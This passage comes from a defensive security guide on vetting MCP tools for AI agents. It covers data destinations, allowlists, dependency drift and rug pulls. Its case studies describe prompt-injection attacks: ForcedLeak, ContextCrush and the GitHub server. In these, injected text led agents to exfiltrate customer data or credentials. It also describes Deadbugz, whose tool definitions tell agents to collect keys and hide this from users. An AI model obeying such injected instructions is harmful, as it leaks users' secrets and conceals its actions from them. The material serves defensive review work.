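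Ye and colleagues tested generated tool descriptions on 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and, on average, 87.7% with the generated ones. The cheapest of the three commercial models they tried took about 26 seconds and $0.013 per tool. None of the instructions or biased terms from seven published poisoning attacks remained in the generated descriptions.

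These results show that the generated descriptions are usable, but not that they are complete. An agent can finish a task even if the description doesn't mention that the tool uploads data or stores a copy. The system also drops statements that it can't test by running the tool, which could easily include those about what happens to data inside the tool.

One experiment suggests that generated descriptions convey missing security checks less well than missing features. Researchers made copies of tools with the security checks removed, generated descriptions for both versions, and let an agent choose between them. The agent chose the weaker copy 41.6% of the time; it would have done so about half the time if the descriptions had conveyed nothing about the difference. When the researchers instead disabled two features, the agent chose the weaker copy 14.5% of the time. A reviewer who uses generated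 descriptions should therefore look for security checks in the code.

The method also requires code that is not malicious and that the reviewer can read. Ye and colleagues exclude tools with malicious code, reasoning that antivirus software and code scanners can detect it. That is optimistic for packages like postmark-mcp, whose harmful change was ordinary code. They also exclude closed-source and remote tools, because outsiders cannot verify what runs on the server. This second exclusion covers a large part of the market. In Afsar's August 2026 count of the registry, 49.7% of servers were available only remotely and 43.6% only as packages to install.

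A language model could rewrite the provider's description of a remote tool in neutral words. That might remove an injected instruction, but it wouldn't correct a false claim. Test calls can reveal some errors, such as a weather tool that returns exchange rates, but not whether the server keeps a copy of the data it receives without disclosure.

### A read-only search tool that logs every query

Suppose a company connects its agent to a tool that searches a legal document library. The provider has labelled the tool `readOnlyHint: true`. The tool never changes a document, but its server logs every query. Is the label accurate?

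A tool that keeps an ordinary technical log can reasonably be called read-only. The label exists mainly to help a client decide whether to ask the user before a call, and a user who is asked about a search wants to know whether it could damage anything. Read literally, the label may be false, because a read-only tool doesn't modify its environment and adding a line to a log modifies something. But almost every server records the requests it handles, to find faults or detect abuse. If those records counted, hardly any remote tool could be read-only, and the label would no longer distinguish a search from a deletion. Shi, Zhang and colleagues take a similar view, and their software treats Python's standard logging functions as harmless.

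The answer changes if the log affects what the tool does later. The researchers' opening example is a weather tool that saves each city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. They count this as a mismatch with a description that mentions only the weather. If the legal search tool used past queries to rank future results, each search would noticeably change what the user sees later. The provider should then set `readOnlyHint` to false, or at least explain the stored history in the description.

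If the tool sends the log to another company, `readOnlyHint` could remain true in the narrow sense that the documents are unchanged. But the description would be incomplete, and `openWorldHint: false` would be hard to defend. Shi, Zhang and colleagues classify a very similar case, a local file search that uploads the search term, as an undeclared data leak.

An accurate `readOnlyHint` label doesn't guarantee that a tool is safe to use. A lawyer might search for "unfair dismissal after disclosing pregnancy" together with an employee's name. The provider's log would then hold a confidential fact about that employee, even though the search changed nothing. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would send the query without showing it to anyone. None of the four labels covers how long a provider keeps a query or who can read it. Until the provider answers those two questions, the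 reviewer can accept the label as accurate but still refuse the tool, or approve it only for searches without names.

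## Where the data goes

A destination is any system or party that receives data, directly or indirectly, because of a call, so the query log in that example is one of the search tool's destinations. A destination can be a log file on the deployer's own machine or a company the deployer has never heard of. The transfer can be unintentional. If a web address contains a customer's name, for example, the site at that address receives the name as soon as any software requests the page. The company that hosts the model is also a destination when it receives a tool's results, though a deployer usually reviews that company once for the whole agent.

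### Four kinds of destination

The postmark-mcp package, which lets an agent send email through the delivery service Postmark, has destinations of all four kinds that a reviewer needs to look for. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the package's code. Apart from the line that makes it malicious, the code for its `sendEmail` tool is ordinary, and it sends data to the following places:

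- The server that receives the arguments, meaning the values the model puts into a call. Here the server is a program on the deployer's machine. With a remote tool, it belongs to another company.
- The services that the server calls. This server passes the whole email to Postmark.
- The places where the server logs or stores data. The code writes each email's recipient and subject to an error log. It also switches on Postmark's tracking, which records when people open the email or follow its links.
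- Recipients chosen in the arguments. The `to` input decides who gets the email. The `attachmentUrls` input makes the server fetch files from any web address the model supplies, so an input that seems only to bring data in can also carry data out.

These destinations differ in who chooses them. The deployer chooses the server. The tool's author chooses the services and the logs, and can change both in an update. The model chooses the recipients in the arguments of each call, so a reviewer can't list them in advance and has to approve a rule instead, such as "only addresses at our own company". The yes-or-no label `openWorldHint` can't express any of these differences.

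### A data-flow record for one tool

A data-flow record lists what a tool sends, who receives it, why, how long they keep it and how the reviewer knows this. The record below covers `sendEmail` without the malicious line.

| Data | Recipient | Purpose | Retention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs | The server, on the deployer's machine | To build the email | Until the call ends | Code |
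| Addresses, subject, body and attachments | Postmark | To deliver the email | Unknown until Postmark states it | Code; Postmark's terms |
| Recipient's address and the subject | The server's error log | To find faults | Depends on the application that captures the log | Code |
| When a recipient opens the email or follows a link | Postmark | To measure the response | Unknown until Postmark states it | Code |
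| The whole email | The address in `to` | To inform that person | The recipient decides | The inputs of each call |
| The web address of each attachment | The site at that address | To fetch the file | The site decides | Code; the inputs of each call |

To make this record, the reviewer traces each input in the schema to every place where the code sends or saves it. The first column should describe what each input will contain in practice. The schema lists `textBody` as plain text, but for the finance team in Microsoft's scenario it would contain correspondence with suppliers about money.

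The evidence column shows how far to trust the rest of a row. Code shows what one version of the tool can do, a test with invented data shows what the tool did on one occasion, and a contract shows only what the provider has promised. For a remote tool, the deployer can observe the transfer to the server but usually has to rely on the provider's account of what happens to the data afterward.

"Unknown" is an acceptable entry for retention, because the deployer can then decide to keep confidential data away from that recipient. If a recipient has no purpose for receiving the data, that is a reason to refuse the tool.

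### The postmark-mcp case

On 15 September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak published the first version of postmark-mcp on npm. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, says he copied the code from Postmark's official project on GitHub and published it under the same name. Postmark says it had no involvement and had never published its own MCP server on npm, so npm had no official version to compare with the copy.

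Koi counts fifteen clean versions before version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News dates to 17 September. That version began sending a blind copy of each email to an address at giftshop.club, a domain Koi links to another of the developer's projects. The recipient of an email can't see who received a blind copy. Snyk compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found no other notable change. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also places the change in version 1.0.16.

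In the code that Snyk printed, the package's `sendEmail` tool adds a blind copy, but its `sendEmailWithTemplate` tool does not. Accounts of the case often say that the package copied every email, but that version would not have copied any email from a company that sent everything through templates.

This required no change to the tool's definition. `sendEmail` had a name, no description and eight inputs, none of them for blind copies. The server added the extra address after the model had produced the call, so a user who read every input before approving would have seen a normal email. The message returned to the model named only the intended recipient and the subject. The version number that the server gave to clients also stayed at 1.0.0. Neither software that compares tool definitions nor a scanner for injected instructions would have detected the change.

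The data-flow record, however, would have needed a new row for the whole email sent to an address at giftshop.club, a transfer that serves no purpose in an email tool. To discover this, someone would have had to read the new version's code or check the blind-copy field in Postmark's record of sent messages.

The postmark-mcp package was clean for about two days before it turned malicious. Koi writes that a tool like this can be legitimate for months first, and that developers had come to rely on postmark-mcp, but the dates don't support this for postmark-mcp itself. The developer borrowed Postmark's name and working code, and fifteen releases in two days made the package look long established. A reviewer should therefore check the dates of a package's releases as well as their number, and confirm with the company whose name it uses that the package is official.

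The number of victims is unknown. Koi says it can "only guestimate" the impact, and its estimate starts from 1,500 downloads a week. It assumes that 20% of these were in active use and treats each as a separate organisation, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumes that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi doesn't explain the 20%. The Hacker News puts total downloads at 1,643, so Koi's weekly figure is close to the package's lifetime total. Some downloads were probably automatic copies by mirrors and scanners, which send no email. Koi, Snyk and Postmark don't name any victims.

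Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Existing installations kept working and kept sending the blind copy. Koi calls this the first malicious MCP server found in real use, while Snyk says "perhaps the first".

### Why an approved domain is not a safe destination

Many companies keep an allowlist, a list of domains to which their systems may send data. But a domain name doesn't determine who will read the data sent there. Other people may be able to use the same site, someone else may take over the domain, or the site may forward requests elsewhere. Each of these has happened or could have happened with a well-known product.

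Context7 is an MCP server that supplies coding assistants with up-to-date documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that it had more than 8 million npm downloads when Noma Labs, Noma Security's research team, disclosed a flaw in it. The flaw was in a feature for custom instructions, which the server passed to the user's agent without sanitizing them, according to VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*. An attacker could use the instructions to make the agent collect passwords and keys from a developer's configuration files, send them to a service the attacker controlled, and delete files.

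This attack sent the data to an ordinary code-hosting site, which a software company can hardly block because its own developers store their work there. A network filter that checks only the domain can't distinguish an agent that updates the company's project from one that writes the company's passwords into a stranger's project.

Infosecurity Magazine calls the Context7 flaw critical, while VulnCheck rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. In its detailed scores, VulnCheck rates the harm to Context7 itself as none and the harm to connected systems as high. A reviewer who looks only at the overall score could underestimate the harm to an agent with valuable access.

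**A domain that changes hands.** *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts Noma's report on an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents. The attacker starts by entering instructions in a public web form that prospective customers use to contact a company. One field accepts 42,000 characters, enough for a long set of instructions. When an employee later asks the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent reads the instructions, looks up the email addresses of other prospective customers, and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the stolen email addresses, so any software that loads the image sends them to the image's host.

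To prevent this, Salesforce let its pages load images only from domains on a list, but one of those domains, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired. The researchers bought it for $5 and received the data there. They reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September.

An attacker could probably have used an amazonaws.com address instead of the expired domain. The same list allowed images from any such address, and any Amazon customer can host files there and log who requests them.

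Salesforce took back the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the company's assurance that this will "ensure no malicious links are called or generated". That is too strong, because the new protection is also an allowlist and fails in the same way if an attacker gains control of a listed address. Each customer's administrators have to maintain their own entries, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. The security company PromptArmor advises them to add every address explicitly, avoid wildcards that cover sites where outsiders can post content, and block images from any domain that doesn't need to supply them.

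Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases includes a general tool for web requests. The deployer sets the site, and the model can supply part of the path, the text after the site's name in a web address. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how requests could still reach a different site. The Toolbox followed redirects, which are server responses that send the client to a new address, without checking where they led. Some sites have an "open redirect", a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the request contains. An attacker could use a suitable path to steer the tool through such a page to an outside server, or to an internal system that outsiders can't normally reach.

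Google had already fixed a related weakness. The May release notes *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0* (2026) list a fix that keeps paths within the part of the site that the deployer had set. The redirect flaw remained after that fix, and OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists the later version 1.4.0 as the last affected. Checking the first address a tool requests doesn't show where the reply will redirect it, so software has to check every address in the chain. Google rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10, and its detailed scores indicate that Google knew of no attacks using the flaw.

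### The three conditions for data theft

Besides a bad allowlist entry, ForcedLeak needed the other two conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta: the agent could read customer records, and strangers could write text that it would read. Willison (2025) discussed the case on his blog. His earlier post, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), lists the three conditions as private data, untrusted content and outside communication, and counts any text or image that an attacker could control as untrusted. If a deployer removes any one of the three, this kind of theft fails.

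The third condition is easy to overlook because many functions satisfy it, including some that don't look like sending a message. Willison includes an API request, an image that the application loads, and a link that the user might click.

The risk depends on the whole session, so a tool that is safe in one agent can be dangerous in another. The table gives ratings for four hypothetical tools.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
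|---|---|---|---|
| Search the user's mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read a web page | No | Yes | Yes |
| Look up staff salaries | Yes | No | No |
| Add numbers on the local machine | No | No | No |

An agent with both the mailbox tool and the web reader meets all three conditions, although no single tool here does. An attacker can send an email that instructs the agent to request a web address containing the text of another email. An agent with the salary tool and the web reader also meets all three conditions. If a company approved the mailbox tool last year and adds the web reader today, the mailbox tool needs another review even though nobody has changed it.

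Let *p*(*t*) be the set of conditions that tool *t* meets. A session is exposed if the union of *p*(*t*) over all its tools contains all three conditions. A reviewer therefore only has to rate each tool once and combine the ratings for the tools an agent has, instead of reviewing each of the 1,023 combinations that ten tools can form.

The application's own functions also need ratings. In ForcedLeak, the data left through an image in the agent's answer, and a list of the agent's tools might not have included displaying images.

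A third-party remote tool usually meets two of the conditions by itself, as the bank-details tool did in Microsoft's invoice scenario. One provider's server sometimes meets all three. Willison cites an attack on GitHub's official server. That server could read strangers' public comments, access private projects, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

The three conditions describe data theft through instructions to the model, which is only one way to lose data. The postmark-mcp package's own code stole emails, so the theft didn't require untrusted text. An agent can also put too much private data into a non-malicious tool's inputs with no attacker present. An attacker who wants to delete files, as in ContextCrush, doesn't need a way to send data out.

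An agent that meets all three conditions won't necessarily leak data. Willison wrote in June 2025 that a model would very probably obey a web page that told it to email private data to an attacker. The best models of 2026 often resist such blatant instructions but do worse against plausible ones. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid meeting all three conditions. This is impractical for many useful agents. An assistant that reads and answers email, for example, meets all three from the start. A deployer can sometimes split the work, so that one agent reads web pages without access to private data and another handles private data without access to the web. This helps only if the first agent's output reaches the second in a restricted form, such as a number or a choice from a list, because a free-text summary could carry the attacker's instructions.

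### What each control can and cannot stop

Willison reports that vendors usually fixed flaws of this kind by closing the route through which data could leave. Deployers can do the same, but the available controls work at different points, and each leaves some routes open.

An outbound network allowlist, enforced by a firewall or proxy, lets a program connect only to approved hosts. It works well against a server that contacts an unknown address. It would also have limited the redirect flaw, because following a redirect to another host opens a new connection that the firewall can refuse. The rules have to cover internal addresses too, since a redirect can point to one. They also have to apply to the machine that makes the request. In ForcedLeak, the software that displayed the agent's answer requested the image, so the request might never have reached a firewall around the agent alone.

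A network allowlist would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the package contacted only Postmark, which every user of the tool had to allow. Postmark's own systems then delivered the blind copy. Snyk advised victims to block giftshop.club at the edge of their networks, but for the same reason, this would not have stopped the copying of emails sent through the package. Each allowlist entry should also have an owner who checks that the domain still belongs to the expected company and that the agent still needs it.

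Fixed recipients are a tighter control where the job allows them. The deployer can have the model provide a supplier number instead of an email address, and ordinary software then looks up the address on file. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, this would have stopped the agent from redirecting an email to the attacker. The same approach can restrict any parameter that accepts a free address, but it doesn't suit a general email assistant, which has to write to new people. A check on the inputs the model supplies would also miss the extra recipient in postmark-mcp, because the server's code added it after the point where the check would run. To catch that, the company would have to send outgoing mail through its own gateway that rejects unapproved recipients, including blind copies.

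Software can also check arguments for sensitive data before the agent sends a tool call. It recognises fixed formats well, such as card numbers and many kinds of password, but often misses implied facts and reworded data. Checking tool calls would probably have missed ForcedLeak, where the data left in the text of an answer, so the software has to check answers as well. Neither check would have stopped postmark-mcp, because the emails were legitimate and correctly addressed when the model wrote them.

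Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to detect attacks, because an advertised success rate of 95% is a failing grade in web security. His objection is fair when an attacker can try repeatedly, but inspection still catches accidental oversharing, where nobody is trying to evade it. Salesforce also offers masking, which PromptArmor describes as replacing sensitive values with placeholders before the text reaches the model. The agent can't leak the masked values because it never receives them, but masking works only for data that the software recognises and the agent doesn't need.

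Separate credentials limit the private data an agent can reach. If the GitHub agent in Willison's example had held a login for public projects only, it would have had no private data to give the attacker. Each tool should have its own login, with only the rights it needs, so that the company can cancel one login without disrupting the other tools. Snyk told users of postmark-mcp to replace their Postmark keys, which is much easier if no other system uses the same key. But separate credentials can't protect data that the tool has to handle. They also don't always limit where the data can go, because an attacker's instructions could include the attacker's own login for a shared site.

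Koi criticizes MCP for having no sandbox. A sandbox would have kept postmark-mcp away from the other files on a user's machine, but the package needed the emails and a connection to Postmark to do its job, and those were enough to steal the emails. Sandboxes are most useful for tools with narrow needs. For example, a file converter with no network access can't upload a contract, whatever its code does.

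The deployer can't install these controls on a remote provider's systems, so it has to rely on a contract for what happens after the data arrives. The contract should fill the gaps in the data-flow record by stating what the provider may use the data for, how long it keeps the data, which other companies receive it, and how much notice the provider gives before adding another. A provider that breaks these terms may be liable for damages, but the contract doesn't stop the transfer, and the deployer may not learn of a breach for a long time.

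A contract also binds only the company that signed it. Even a business with excellent terms from Postmark had no agreement with phanpak, who published his package under a free software licence. Before relying on a contract, a reviewer should confirm that it is with whoever publishes the code or runs the server. Postmark advises against using any package that bears its name but doesn't appear in its official documentation.

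## How a tool changes after it has been approved

A reviewer approves a tool as it is on one day, but its code, its description and the company behind it can change at any time afterward. Drift is any difference between the approved tool and the one now running, harmful or not. Most drift is ordinary maintenance, so a harmful change, called a rug pull, is easy to mistake for a routine update.

### Seven layers and their version numbers

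An agent tool has at least seven layers that can change separately. People usually check the version number to see whether software has changed, but it reliably tracks only one of these layers.

| Layer | Example of a change | Does a version number reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch command | Someone edits the configuration so that a different program starts | No, unless the edit only changes a version number in the command |
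| Package version | The author publishes 1.2.4 after 1.2.3 | Yes, but the number doesn't show what changed |
| Indirect dependencies | The author of a package that the tool relies on publishes a new release | No |
| Remote code | The operator installs new code on its own server | Only if the operator chooses to report a new number |
| Tool definition | The server sends a different description or schema | No, because a definition has no version field |
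| Behaviour | The same code acts differently because of a new setting or a change in an outside service | No |
| Ownership | The author hands the package to someone else, or a stranger buys the server's expired domain | No |

In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the tool's definition changes but its name does not. The harmful release of postmark-mcp changed the code without changing the definition, and its version number looked no different from those of earlier, clean releases.

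A version number is only a claim by the software's publisher. The MCP specification of July 2026 recommends that servers identify themselves in every result, but each server writes its own identification. The operator of a remote server can replace all of its code and keep reporting the old version number.

### The launch command and the package

A local server's launch command can fix the package version or leave it to the registry. In Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions*, a pinned `npx` entry uses `some-mcp-server@1.2.3` instead of `some-mcp-server`, and a pinned entry for `uvx`, the equivalent launcher for Python packages, uses `some-mcp-server==1.2.3`. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports Noma Security's warning that servers set to "latest" fetch new package versions every time the agent loads. A deployer who approves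 such an entry has in effect approved every future release.

Reviewing a new release before updating the pinned version matters even when the publisher is well known. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that two releases of Microsoft's official agent framework for Python contained a credential stealer. A company that updated its pin to either release without reviewing it would have installed the stealer as well.

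### The packages underneath a pinned version

Pinning a package doesn't necessarily pin the packages it depends on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes a case that James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The configuration named one fixed release of a server, and nobody changed it for five weeks. In that time the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, while its own version number stayed the same. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP programming library.

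The launcher, `uvx`, caused this. The server's project included a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package and a fingerprint of its contents. `uvx` ignored this file and used a looser list of declared dependencies. It usually reused a stored copy of the server's environment, but whenever it rebuilt the environment, it chose versions of roughly 60 packages afresh from PyPI. One server started 162 times in a week, and the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one every couple of days.

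None of this drift was malicious, as far as the account shows. It matters because a server that rebuilds can pick up a malicious release of a hijacked package, even though attackers can often keep such a release available for only minutes or hours. Suppose a malicious release is live for four hours and a server rebuilds once every 48 hours at a random time. The rebuild has a one in twelve chance of falling within those four hours. If a company has ten such servers that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one picks up the release is about 58%.

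Attackers have already compromised packages that MCP servers depend on. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes malicious versions of npm packages on which the official MCP library for TypeScript indirectly depends. Any server built with that library was potentially vulnerable, through no fault of its author. The npm packages were also widely used in ordinary software, and their malicious versions disappeared quickly. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. The servers on Corelight's workstation would have been a valuable target because in one week they made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

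Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. The recommended installation for 23 of them would pull dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. A server that fetches packages only at installation can differ between two machines but won't change overnight on one of them, so fewer than 23 may change the way the workstation's server did. Lagermann also says that every administrator he has spoken to had at least one server with the problem, but they share his line of work, so this is weak evidence about everyone else.

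The fix worked in Corelight's test. The team pinned five servers to an exact state of their code, installed each one once from a lock file with fingerprints, launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and each one's package list matched the one from installation day every time. Two weeks is a short test, but the packages are unlikely to change later because nothing fetches them after installation.

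Frozen code becomes outdated, however. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of these packages affected security. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning.

### Code and owners that change out of sight

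A remote server gives the reviewer no launch command to pin and no list of packages to compare. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of OX Security points out that a remote server can run code entirely different from what its public repository shows, so a review of the repository may not cover the code that answers the agent's calls. The operator could also start the server on a machine in the United States and later send the traffic somewhere else without changing the address the client uses.

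A tool can change owners before anything else about it changes. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* describes event-stream, a popular npm package whose maintainer handed it to a stranger in 2018. The stranger added code that stole from cryptocurrency wallets. In 2021 an attacker used a stolen npm token to take control of ua-parser-js and release a version containing a cryptocurrency miner. In both cases, the next release had a normal version number.

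An attacker can take over a remote server's expired domain much as they can take over an abandoned package. OX Security checked the 5,095 distinct hostnames behind 15,465 publicly indexed servers and found that 2.3% no longer led anywhere. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive the requests of every agent still configured to call the old server, and could answer with any tool definition they liked. Six hostnames is a tiny share, and OX doesn't report that anyone has done this. But the attack is cheap, and an approval that names only the server's address would still seem valid afterwards.

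Sometimes a tool's owner leaves and nobody takes over. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes Glow Labs research on coding sessions where an AI agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. One of these servers lets an agent control a web browser, and a flaw in it allows an attacker to start any program on the user's machine through injected text. When Glow Labs reported the flaw, the maintainers replied that they had archived the project in May 2025 and would not fix it. The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025.

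In 98% of the sessions, the agent seems to have taken the package's name from the model's training data, so the person responsible for a launch command may never have chosen the package in it. The figure doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake, because Glow Labs looked only at sessions with a deprecated server. A tool like the browser server can also become less safe without drifting. Its code is exactly what a reviewer approved in early 2025, but people have since learned how to attack it.

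### Notifications and caches

MCP has three features that help a client keep its copy of a server's tool list up to date.

The oldest mechanism is the list-changed notification, which a server sends when its tools have changed. Under the July specification, a client subscribes to these notifications by opening a stream with `subscriptions/listen` and opting in to `toolsListChanged`. When a notification arrives, the client can request the tool list again.

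The other two are fields that every reply to `tools/list` must now contain. `ttlMs`, called a "freshness hint" in the Model Context Protocol, gives the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh, so a value of 3,600,000 means one hour. `cacheScope` is either "public" or "private" and controls whether shared systems between the client and the server may store the reply. The fields are meant to reduce traffic, since a client with a fresh list doesn't have to keep requesting a new one.

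None of the three features requires the client to get approval before it uses a changed tool. If a provider adds a poisoned sentence to a tool's description and sends a notification, a client that follows the protocol can fetch the new description a second later and put it into the model's context window. Clients that refresh their tool lists faster also expose the model to the poisoned text sooner.

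The server also controls the notification, `ttlMs` and `cacheScope`. A malicious provider can skip the notification, and the client then receives the new text the next time it fetches the list. A long `ttlMs` would delay a poisoned description, but it would also delay the correction after an honest provider found and removed one. If `cacheScope` is public, a shared cache could keep serving the poisoned version to several clients in the meantime.

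Two smaller changes in the July release make it easier to compare a server's tool lists over time. The list should no longer vary from one connection to the next, and servers should return the tools in a consistent order. A difference between yesterday's list and today's is therefore more likely to be a real change, though a server may not follow these rules.

### What an approval is attached to

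Whether a change needs new consent depends on what the client stored when the user approved the tool. If it stored only the server's name or address, the approval covers anything that later appears under that name or address. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that the protocol doesn't require a cryptographic check of a server's identity or content, so trust rests only on a web address or a local path. They wrote this in March, and the protocol's July changelog doesn't add such a requirement.

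OX Security tested how much access a single approval gives in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A malicious server first requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including one of a type that usually stores passwords and keys, and received them without another prompt. According to OX's summary, quoted in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026), Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow" and that a model's ability to notice malicious content is not a security boundary.

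Anthropic's reply is a reasonable description of the button, since "always" is clear. A newer model might also have refused the second request, as the test used Haiku 3.5, which is old and small. But the permission system gave no protection once the user had clicked, and the user had seen only the harmless file. The test changed only the request and kept the tool the same. If an approval still applies after the request changes, it would presumably still apply after the tool's description changes, unless the client checks for that separately.

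### Deadbugz, a server that changes after three calls

In August 2026 the company Pillar Security found a live server whose definitions change in this way. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes the server, `productivity-suite`, which has two harmless-looking tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. The server counts each client's calls. After the third call, the tools keep their names, but the server's replies to `tools/list` contain instructions for the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and command history, and to hide this from the user.

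Pillar confirmed the behaviour on the live server and in its public source code. After Pillar's researchers sent three harmless requests, the server returned malicious instructions in a prompt template, another kind of text that MCP servers can offer. The source code contains the same trigger and shows that the tool descriptions change along with the template.

The server's code declares support for the list-changed notification, which normally keeps tools up to date. Here, it would help the server deliver its malicious instructions promptly.

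Deadbugz is hard to classify. From the client's side it is a rug pull, because the definition changes after a period of normal use, but the server was also malicious from the start, because its code already contained the harmful text. Pinning the code would not have helped, since the same version produces both definitions. A reviewer who read the code would have found the trigger, but one who only listed the tools and tried each of them once would have seen nothing wrong in those two calls.

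The campaign seems to have failed. One GitHub account sent 23 pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects, within 74 minutes on 10 August. Twenty-one of them attacked a project's MCP launch configuration, 17 by adding the server's address and four by making the configuration run a hidden script. At the time of Pillar's report, no project had merged any of the 23 through GitHub, and Fogel names no victims. But a busy maintainer could easily have taken one of the configuration changes for a routine edit.

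### How often registry descriptions change

The only long measurement of change in this area covers the official MCP registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, which together listed 19,099 different servers. Bharti runs a commercial scanner for these entries, but has released the data and the code behind the main results.

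Three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed any part of their registry entry. Of the servers Bharti could follow for 30 days, 3.32% changed their description in that time. Over 89 days the figure was 6.85%, but this is less certain because only servers that were in the registry early on could be followed that long.

These registry descriptions each cover a whole server in at most 100 characters. A model instead reads the tool definitions that the server sends, which the study did not examine. A provider could rewrite every tool description without touching the registry entry, as Deadbugz would have done. The 6.85% is therefore neither an estimate of nor an upper limit on how often tool definitions change. Bharti says the data put no limit on how long a poisoned tool might go unnoticed.

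Past changes are of limited use in choosing which servers to recheck. Bharti ranked servers by how much they changed in their first 44 days, then looked at which descriptions changed afterwards. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only 19.3% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed. A ranking based on 60 days caught 21.5%.

Past changes predict future ones. Of the servers that changed their description in the first half of the period, 13.8% changed it again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only about 5% of servers had an earlier change. In a group of 1,000 servers with these proportions, about 7 of the 50 with an earlier change would change their description again, and about 27 of the other 950 would change theirs for the first time. A reviewer who rechecked only those 50 would therefore miss about four in five of the new changes.

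New servers make the shortfall worse, because about half of the servers that changed their descriptions joined the registry after the ranking was made. When these are included, the ranking caught only about one changed description in ten. New servers also change their descriptions more often than established ones. In one group that Bharti followed from arrival, the rate fell from 3.6 description changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 0.7 in the tenth. If tool definitions follow the same pattern as registry text, a tool may deserve more attention in the first weeks after approval than later.

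Over 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed. The share was this low because the same servers changed repeatedly, with the busiest 5% accounting for 61% of all changes. Extrapolating from the daily rate would therefore overestimate the workload. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed in some field. If those changes fell on servers at random each day, the share changed after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%.

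Scan results can go out of date too. When Bharti checked 18,543 verdicts from the scanner, 747 (4.03%) applied to a description that the registry no longer published. Just over half of those had been out of date from the start, because the scanner was working from an old copy of the registry. Outsiders can't check these figures, but a clean scan result is useful to a deployer only if it applies to the current description.

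### Rug pulls and tools that are malicious from the start

OX Security's *Plug and Pray* report suggests that rug pulls, despite the attention they receive, are less common than components that are malicious from the start. The company analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, npm and PyPI packages, and agent skills (written instructions that an agent loads). Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed, and that 67% ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, where nobody else can verify the code.

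The article doesn't state what these percentages are shares of, so neither supports a precise conclusion. The 82% probably refers to the servers that OX flagged, since four fifths of all MCP servers can hardly be malicious. The article doesn't give the number of flagged servers. The 67% could refer to the flagged servers or to all servers. In Afsar's count of the official registry, at most 56% of servers were available remotely, so either OX drew on other registries or malicious servers are more often remote than servers in general.

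A server that was malicious when OX first observed it may not have been malicious from the start. If a remote server turned malicious in June and OX first checked it in July, OX would have found it already malicious, and nobody outside could recover the earlier version. A server that will turn malicious next year also counts as harmless today. Both errors make rug pulls look rarer than they are. Still, the errors would have to be very large to reverse the result, and it is plausible that most attackers don't bother to build a reputation first.

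Confirmed field cases of harmful changes to a tool's definition are rarer still. Deadbugz is the only case described here in which researchers caught a live server making such a change, and its harmful text was there from the start. The Microsoft scenario is an illustration. In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated, but did not observe in the field, that a tool could change its description later and make a trusted WhatsApp tool leak messages. The postmark-mcp package was a real rug pull, but in its code. Fogel mentions a second package, documented by Koi, that began as a working tool and gained backdoors through an update.

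In a related case among agent skills, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found attackers had copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. Noma had argued that skills resist rug pulls because they are usually static files that someone has to update by hand. Manual updates protect people who never update, but not those who install the skill after the change.

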